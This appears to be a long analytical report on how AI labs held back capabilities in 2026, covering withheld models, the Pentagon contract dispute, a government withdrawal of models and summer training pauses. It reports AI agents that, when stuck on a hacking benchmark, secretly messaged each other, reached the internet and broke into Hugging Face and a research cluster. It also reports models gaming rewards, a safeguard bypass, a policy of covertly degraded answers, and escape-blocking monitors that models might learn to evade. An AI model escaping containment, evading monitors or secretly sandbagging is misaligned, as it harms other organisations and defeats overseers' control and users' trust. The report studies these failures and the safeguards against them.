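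AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model and described the new results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | Finished the first network | Finished the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 attempts | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | never |

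Point Estimate had results only for the earlier checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. According to Epoch, Anthropic gave its partners the newer one on April 7, so Point Estimate compared GPT-5.5 with a weaker model than the one Anthropic was withholding.

Easy tests also made the gap look smaller than it was. Suppose one model's capability is 3 points above a test's difficulty and another's is 4 points above. Under the formula given earlier, they should score 95 and 98 percent, which looks like a tie. On a test 4 points harder, they should score 27 and 50 percent. ExploitBench and ExploitGym are hard enough to separate the models this way, but Point Estimate didn't use either.

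The measured lead also depends on which dates are used. Point Estimate notes that it dated other models by their public release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, which makes Mythos Preview look further ahead. If Epoch had used June 9, when Fable 5 became available to the public, its seven-month figure would have been about five months. However, the relevant date for measuring the frontier is when a model first exists, and an early version of Mythos Preview existed in February.

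Epoch's index is therefore the better guide to what Anthropic withheld, but the seven-month figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily. AISI made only ten attempts with each model. If the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5 were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of six successes to three, or wider, in Mythos Preview's favour almost one time in five. The result on the second network makes chance a less likely explanation.

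AISI also stresses that its test networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results don't prove that either model could attack a well-protected company. It found that both models were well above the earlier trend, in which the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model could complete doubled every 4.7 months. It couldn't tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

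### How long before someone else offered it

How long the public waited for a model as capable as Mythos Preview depends on which version of Mythos Preview is used for comparison. GPT-5.5 reached the earlier checkpoint's level and was on sale by early May, within four weeks of Anthropic's April 7 announcement. OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before that date, so the announcement can't have prompted it.

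The wait was longer when measured against the version Anthropic gave its partners. On Epoch's central estimates, Mythos Preview was four months further ahead of trend than GPT-5.5. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of trend, it would have reached Mythos Preview's level about four months after April 7, in early August. OpenAI may also have limited what ordinary customers could do with its models, which would have extended the wait.

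Attackers could get the capability no later than the release of an open-weight model that has it, because a company can't monitor or withdraw a model that people have downloaded. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, security expert Alex Stamos called Glasswing "really necessary" and said defenders had about six months before open-weight models caught up. Mantell and Stewart estimate that in October, Z.ai's model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. That puts it level with the closed models of March or April, when Mythos Preview was new. If their comparison includes Mythos Preview, Stamos's forecast was almost exactly right.

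| Standard | When others may have met it | Wait after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | by early May, with GPT-5.5 | 4 weeks or less |
| Partners' version, from OpenAI | early August, on Epoch's central estimates | 4 months |
| Roughly similar skill in a downloadable model | October, from Z.ai | 6 months |

If we count the six months to October as the step delay, pass-through for public access was between 15 and 100 percent. The range is wide because nobody has established what level of skill makes a model too dangerous to release. The frontier delay was zero because Anthropic had already trained the model.

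Public access is the more useful measure here, since Anthropic was worried about who could use the model. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic gave the full model to defenders first, so each month of delay gave them another month with a tool most attackers lacked. Four weeks is still a short time to fix thousands of flaws.

### What Anthropic did not hold back

Anthropic kept using the model itself. It carried out a 24-hour safety review, its first for internal use, before letting staff use the early version widely. Staff had been using the model for six weeks by the April announcement.

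The model helped Anthropic's research, but by less than the fourfold gain in output that staff reported. Anthropic estimates that such a gain less than doubles overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas on a large scale. It thinks productivity gains would have to be roughly ten times larger to double progress. Several early reports that the model had made a major discovery by itself turned out to be exaggerated.

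Any gain from Mythos Preview, even if modest, went mostly to Anthropic. OpenAI could not use the model for its own research or train on its outputs, and the Glasswing partners could use it only for defensive security work. From competitors' perspective, Anthropic did not slow down, because it kept using a useful tool while delaying their access to it. This probably lengthened Anthropic's lead.

Competitors still learned about the model. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a data leak revealed it in March. In April, Anthropic published its test scores and a long system card. Every lab then knew that such a model was possible, and executives deciding whether to pay for a similar one no longer had to guess whether it would work.

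Anthropic attributed the model's unusually large gains to specific advances by its human researchers, but it shared the details only with outside reviewers. Nobody could rebuild Mythos Preview from its system card the way two students had rebuilt GPT-2. The announcement may have made rivals more willing to spend, but they still had to find the method themselves.

### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

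The June release also limited help with developing the most advanced AI models. The limits covered requests about pretraining, the infrastructure for training a model across many computers, and AI chip design. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the company worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

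Users could see when the limits on cybersecurity and biology took effect, but at first they couldn't see when these limits did. According to the original wording, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user, instead of switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to Goldman's 2026 Fortune article, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

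Researchers found the passage in the 319-page document within hours, and many were furious. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that it would hold back medical research that depends on AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought this "secret sabotage" made it much more believable that labs exaggerate AI's dangers to justify monopolies.

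The secrecy was the worst part of the policy. A user may build on a deliberately bad answer without realizing it, whereas a refusal would let them turn to another model. Hidden limits are presumably harder to get around, because users can't learn which requests trigger them. But once people know that a model sometimes gives worse answers on purpose, they have reason to suspect that its ordinary mistakes are deliberate too.

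Anthropic reversed this part of the policy the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Opus 4.8 would now visibly take over such requests in Anthropic's apps. Software developers who connect to the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic kept the limits, which it said would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

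Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the limits themselves. He argued that the lab with the best model should let everyone else use it for frontier research but agree not to do so itself. The frontier would then not advance "by definition", he said. This is true only until a rival catches up. If lab A leads by three months, stops using its best model for research and sells it to lab B, B will probably catch up in less than three months and can then use the model to go further.

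But Howard was right that Anthropic's rule doesn't slow Anthropic. Its staff used Mythos 5 for their own research before the release and could keep doing so afterward. If the limits leave B four months behind instead of three, A still reaches the next capability on the same date. The extra month matters only if A later holds back, because A could then wait four months before B overtook it. A lab that keeps its best tools from competitors can therefore make its future restraint more effective, but it can just as easily use the longer lead to make money.

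The limits are also badly matched to their stated purpose. They are meant to avoid helping developers with weak safeguards, but they apply to everyone who works on frontier models, however careful they are. OpenAI and Google would lose little because they have strong models of their own. A small lab or academic group that relies on buying access would lose more, though it is much less likely to overtake Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, concedes that the motive may be partly competitive and considers that legitimate too.

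### Publicity, customers and chips

Critics had questioned Anthropic's motives from the start. According to Claw Times, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian that Anthropic had not substantiated its claims about Mythos Preview. Calling a product too dangerous to sell attracts attention, and Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in early June, shortly before it released Fable 5.

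The independent tests weaken the claim that Anthropic made the danger up. AISI saw the model do things that no other model had done, and Epoch concluded that the model's cybersecurity skills were more than hype, despite doubts about how much better it was at finding flaws. But an accurate warning can still be good publicity. Glasswing also introduced Anthropic's best model to some of the world's largest companies, first with free credits and then at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Free trials for large customers are ordinary sales practice, though a company that believed its own warning would also give defenders access.

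In *The Compute Confession*, published on the day of the announcement, Pouladian (2026) argued that the real constraint was that Anthropic lacked the hardware to run the model for everyone. Anthropic's plans for Fable 5 give this some support. Although Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, and to restore it once there was enough capacity.

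A chip shortage could explain why the public had no model of this class for 63 days, but not why Anthropic kept the cybersecurity limits after it had a cheaper model on general sale. When its classifiers blocked harmless requests, Anthropic switched those customers to a weaker model and accepted their complaints. It would have had no reason to do this if hardware had been the only problem.

The shortage does affect how much credit Anthropic deserves. As with the missing servers in 2022, a lab that couldn't have served many customers anyway gives up little by making them wait. Anthropic's restraint from April to June may therefore have been sincere and still have required little sacrifice. It gave up more by keeping limits after June, because it then had a product that people wanted to use for the work it was blocking.

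## Refused contracts and withdrawn products in 2026

In February 2026 the US government banned Anthropic's products from federal agencies after the company refused a Pentagon demand, and in June it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks. Both events show how quickly buyers can find a substitute. People who argue that if one lab doesn't do something, another will, usually take this for granted.

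### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sued over the ban, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

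In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

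Officials told Axios that the military could not practically argue over individual uses with a supplier (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. A commander could hardly do that in the middle of an operation. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say in operations beyond its two limits.

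On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the replacement argument from the buyer's side, telling Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

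Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI had an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### Two sets of terms

OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus one against high-stakes automated decisions. It published parts of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department) in 2026. The two companies word their positions differently, though the positions sound nearly identical in summary.

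| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | all lawful uses, with two exceptions | "all lawful purposes", with limits tied mostly to existing rules |
| Surveillance | no mass surveillance of Americans | no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans (added March 2) |
| Weapons | no lethal autonomous warfare | no independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
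| Enforcement | the contract alone | the contract, plus OpenAI's own filters and staff |

The largest difference concerns weapons. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control of some weapon, Anthropic's ban would still apply, but OpenAI's clause might not. OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes don't matter. The published text partly supports this, because it cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date. But the phrase about when policy requires human control has no date, so a lawyer could dispute whether later changes apply. OpenAI also says it provides its models only through the cloud, and it thinks fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device.

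OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on surveillance are closer. OpenAI's March 2 addition covers personal data that the government buys from companies, and intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. This partly addresses Amodei's worry about gaps in the law. However, the addition still prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and Anthropic had also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

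By its own account, OpenAI is in a stronger position than Anthropic on enforcement. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. OpenAI says it runs its own safety filters, can update them, and involves staff with security clearances. Outsiders can't check how well this works on a classified network.

OpenAI says it stayed out of classified work until February because its safeguards weren't ready. Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts* adds that OpenAI was happy to leave this burden to Anthropic. So Anthropic had been the Pentagon's only supplier for classified work partly because OpenAI was holding back.

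### A contract in hours, a replacement in seven months

OpenAI's speed suggests that Anthropic was almost perfectly replaceable. The Pentagon took much longer to stop using Claude.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | OpenAI reaches its agreement | 0 |
| March 18 | The press reports that the government is starting to use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud | 19 |
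| May 1 | Seven companies sign agreements for classified networks | 63 |
| June 8 | The press reports that the Pentagon is still testing replacements | 101 |
| September 1 | The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude expires | 186 |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | 220 |

Rivals already had suitable models. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were available on the military's unclassified systems, but only Claude was on the classified ones, through the data company Palantir. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that swapping one model for another was simple. But Pentagon users warned in Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months* (2026) that the work would take a year and a half.

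The users were right that replacing Claude would be slow, but they overestimated how long it would take. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, were among the suppliers that signed deals with the Pentagon in May (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Five weeks later, the Pentagon was still testing those companies' models (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*). In September, officials expected to finish moving classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

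Reports differ on how late the Pentagon was in removing Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which relays the BBC's story, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude, including Maven, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) puts the delay at more than a month, which fits the published dates better.

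However, the Pentagon still had a model during those 220 days. Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep providing Claude during the phase-out, so the military could take its time. A court injunction in March also suspended the ban, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. A buyer that suddenly lost its only model would probably have switched faster and suffered more in the meantime.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

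Anthropic told the District Court in evidence that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of the Pentagon agreement. Most of the risk came from the wider ban, which threatened its business with defence contractors and frightened other customers. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons.

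A lab that turns down a contract should normally expect to lose it. Whether the government may punish the lab further is still in dispute. On August 27 the District Court ruled that the ban was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before.

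The government treated Anthropic differently when the company had a model that was harder to replace. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos Preview, and news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA were starting to use it. The District Court took this as a sign that officials had never actually feared sabotage. It also fits a simpler explanation, that officials could find another general-purpose model but had no substitute for Mythos.

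### The models the government withdrew

At 5:21 pm on June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The department used its export control powers, which also apply inside the United States because American law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner there as a "deemed export".

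The order didn't forbid sales to Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed on sale. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had seen a way to bypass the safeguards, but that it revealed only minor, known software flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, traces the order to Amazon researchers who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack.

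Two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, though less forcefully. Two White House offices asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. Trump had ordered agencies on June 2 to design a system for vetting models, but Fortune (2026) reported that the system did not exist yet. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official later disputed that OpenAI had needed permission.

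| Model | Method | Restricted | Customers with access meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | export controls | June 12 to July 1 | none |
| Mythos 5 | export controls | June 12 to June 30 | from June 26, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| GPT-5.6 | request from the White House | June 26 to July 9 | about 20 approved companies |

The government imposed the June withdrawal, so it is evidence of how buyers cope without a model but not of how a lab chooses to hold back. Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable 5 down voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

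### Where the customers went

Customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, buy GPT-5.5 or try another company's model. They could not upgrade to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI did not release it generally until eight days after Fable 5 returned. For five days the public could not get either company's newest model. OpenAI was close to offering a replacement, and might have done so in late June if the government had not intervened.

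There is little evidence that customers changed suppliers. Bove wrote that the return of the models restored the market to its earlier state, but gave no figures for customers who had left or come back. The withdrawal was a weak test of loyalty because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have built much around it. The easiest replacement was also an older Anthropic model, so many customers could change models without changing suppliers. A company that had used Fable 5 for a year would have lost more from its withdrawal and had more work to do to replace it.

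Buyers outside the United States had a stronger reason to look elsewhere after learning that the US government could cut them off in an evening. DeepLearning.AI's article argues that other countries now have a strong incentive to develop their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. If they do, the effect will take years to appear and will be hard to separate from the effects of their other reasons for wanting independence.

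Fable 5 also came back more restricted. Anthropic added safeguards that sent more cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, and some users complained that the model now blocked basic biology questions and routine programming. The company also promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

### No change to the frontier

Both events changed who could use the models and on what terms, but neither shows that any capability arrived earlier or later. The Pentagon replaced one existing model with others that companies had built for their ordinary customers, and the June order removed models that Anthropic had already trained.

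The refused contracts and withdrawn products may have had small indirect effects. OpenAI may have spent some of its new revenue on research, and Anthropic's foreign researchers went without its newest models for up to 18 days. They still had the previous models, so they probably lost much less than 18 days of progress. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect, and both would be tiny compared with the ordinary uncertainty in a lab's schedule.

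### What a refusal can still change

Anthropic's refusal may have improved the terms OpenAI got as its replacement. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract. By March 2 the Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's request for an explicit ban on domestic surveillance. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. OpenAI might have asked for the ban anyway, since it describes its red lines as common among frontier labs. But the public dispute over domestic surveillance made the request easier to justify and harder to refuse.

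The Pentagon may have been willing to settle with Anthropic. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The District Court thought the government might well have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company.

A refusal also creates work for the buyer. The Pentagon had to spend seven months moving its systems to other models. The prospect of that work gives a supplier some bargaining power, but using it encourages the buyer to depend on that supplier less. Michael told Fortune (2026) that realising how much the Pentagon relied on one company was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership". Nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon had contracts with seven other companies. The next lab to refuse will be easier to replace, and the two forbidden uses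 will stay forbidden only if all seven suppliers refuse them too.

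## The training pauses of summer 2026 and how rivals responded

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their training after their models broke into other organisations' computers. A training pause can delay the frontier, unlike withholding a model or refusing a contract. The pauses also give some evidence of how competitors behave when a leading lab slows down, because Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese labs were free to pause too, carry on or speed up.

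### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Agents running on one of them, an internal model never meant for release, found that they could use a service for installing software to leave one another messages and reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant.

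In July OpenAI tested the model on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, with reduced safeguards. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved. Agents that got stuck on these looked for the answers elsewhere, and from July 10 they broke into Hugging Face's servers. By July 19 they had also taken control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found the agents after a security alert that day, and it disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21.

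### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared each kind of work to resume separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says the company also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI didn't mention pausing pretraining.

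It also gave no dates for the two weeks. They probably began in July, because *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on July 28 and just over 1,200 when Axios reported Altman as saying that the breach had forced a training pause.

In a larger step that got less attention, OpenAI put its biggest planned RL run on hold until it had more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave. The run was still on hold on August 26, and OpenAI gave no start date. Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads the company's alignment work, as saying that it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

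OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down. On August 7 it said its next model, Astra, might have reached the Preparedness Framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until the safeguards required at that level were ready. Astra had taken no part in the break-in. Because OpenAI had both the incident and Astra's abilities to respond to, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to any delay.

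Before restarting work, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring to all RL and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they must stop the training or testing that triggered it.

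OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, the lab can then do 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 83 percent, as much of that work, so it loses two weeks' worth every twelve weeks. The estimate covers running models, not all of training, and OpenAI can buy more chips. Even so, over a year the new rules could easily slow the company more than the pause did.

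### What Anthropic stopped

Fortune's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes a narrower pause, which applied only to RL on unreleased models in "higher-risk" environments (environments are the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). Anthropic also stopped outside parties' cybersecurity tests of those models and briefly stopped its own.

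The cause was four incidents. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three in which Claude models had got into real computer systems because an outside tester had mistakenly left internet access open. On August 4 AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that allowed internet access.

Anthropic used the pause to build a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before they run, ends the task and alerts a human. It had to adapt the classifier for RL, because a model that earns rewards under a monitor may learn to evade it. By August 31 most RL had resumed, but some environments remained paused until they could get a manual review or a better classifier.

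| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Hugging Face break-in, disclosed July 21 | incidents disclosed July 30 and August 4 |
| RL that stopped | latest models intended for deployment | higher-risk environments for unreleased models |
| Length | two weeks | several weeks |
| Still stopped in late August | largest planned RL run, and other work awaiting security upgrades | some high-risk environments |
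| Full announcement | August 18 | August 31 |

Both lengths are the companies' own figures, and neither company said what share of its training had stopped.

Anthropic had also slowed parts of its work earlier in the year. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. That month it began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These steps came months before OpenAI's pause, so they can't have been a response to it.

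### What the other labs did

No other leading lab is known to have paused training. On September 2, Nolan counted Anthropic as the second lab to reveal a pause, so Google, Meta and xAI had not announced one by then. They may have paused privately, as Anthropic did before it published its account.

Meta had the clearest reason to stop. In a letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Senator Bernie Sanders asserted that Meta's models had also escaped the company's control. He cited the incident as a reason for all three companies to stop, and reminded Meta that in 2025 it had promised to stop developing any model that reached its critical risk threshold if it could not reduce the risk. He didn't show that any Meta model had reached that threshold.

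Some evidence suggests that rivals carried on as before. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the fast pace of its rivals and of open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. But a rival that released a model in August had done most of the work before July. We can't tell whether anyone sped up without comparing the labs' training schedules from before and after the pauses, which the labs don't publish. A rival would also have struggled to speed up much in two weeks, since it couldn't have installed many more chips in that time.

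### OpenAI's place at the frontier

OpenAI kept its position despite the pause. It introduced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after announcing the pause. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company trained the model in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 processors. Semafor described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. No model scored higher than Astra on Epoch's index until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November.

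If the two-week pause delayed Astra by two weeks, customers would otherwise have had it on August 20. Since no released model was clearly better, close to 100 percent of that delay could have passed through to the frontier. If Astra had to wait for its own cybersecurity safeguards anyway, the pause may not have delayed its release at all. OpenAI has described "delays to frontier research" without saying how long they were, so the public evidence can't narrow this range.

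OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results from a new test, based on the break-in, of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will attack systems outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it had just spent weeks correcting during the pause, and the next failure may look different.

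### Why a lab might never pause

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI, in which only the winner's system matters. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

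A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows how capable every team is, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That gives the second team a payoff of about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. It will hold back only if *s* − Δ is no greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means that *s* can't exceed Δ ÷ *e*. The leader therefore chooses

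safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Raising the lead to 0.3 lowers that chance to 40 percent, as does keeping the lead at 0.1 and reducing enmity to about 0.17.

The number of teams also matters. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and every capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*, each of *n* teams chooses safety of *μ* ÷ (*n* × *e*), again capped at 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose 0.5 and four choose 0.25. A higher *μ* makes the race safer because capability then matters more relative to cutting corners.

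Most surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when the teams know nothing about capabilities and averages 67 percent when they know everything. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much safety it has to give up to win.

Taken literally, the model predicts that the leading labs would take almost no precautions in 2026, because they were close together, but two of them paused. One reason for the mismatch is that the model has a single winner and a disaster that hurts everyone equally. The break-in hurt OpenAI in particular, because its agents had caused it and the company still has to sell models and hire researchers. A lab in that position gains from fixing the problem even if it cares only about itself.

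The limited size of the pauses also fits the model. A lab with a small lead can be only slightly cautious without losing that lead, and both companies stopped only part of their training, for weeks rather than months.

### Race to the top

With his "race to the top," Amodei assumes that competition can also push labs toward more safety. In his November essay, he describes three ways this can happen. Other companies can adopt a lab's published safety methods, they can copy practices that help it recruit, and the public can oversee AI better when labs publish detailed analyses of its risks.

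As evidence, he relies mostly on his own account of how new employees' messages affected the companies they had turned down. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, but he doesn't name a practice that a competitor adopted as a result.

OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other people who worked on safety or ethics. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as arguing that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, competition for staff gave OpenAI a reason to slow down, though the pressure came from employees threatening to leave rather than from recruits praising a rival.

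But Anthropic didn't set the example. On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it argued that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. OpenAI's disclosure of its own failure in July had also prompted the search in which Anthropic found its first three incidents. Good practice did spread between the two companies that summer, but mainly because OpenAI had published an embarrassing accident.

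Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect exists and usually does good. He worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they turn down about what recruits care about. His main objection is that by staying at the front, Anthropic pulls others toward superintelligence as well as toward its safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because those practices are still far from adequate, particularly as Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place.

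Rivals may have more reason to copy a monitoring system than a delay. Monitoring takes some money and computing power, but it can help a rival win customers, whereas a delay can make it fall behind. Competition for recruits might therefore spread monitoring through the industry without persuading any lab to slow down.

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* is the broadest evidence that people inside the labs want restraint. A July 28 copy of the list shows 1,134 signatories, including 267 who are anonymous. Of the 1,134, 533 work at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. All other companies, including xAI, together account for the remaining 18. The total later rose to 1,386.

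Many signatories were senior, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies within hours, and Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

However, the statement is only a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, so a company could endorse it without changing any of its training runs. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment on the statement and asked labs to start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

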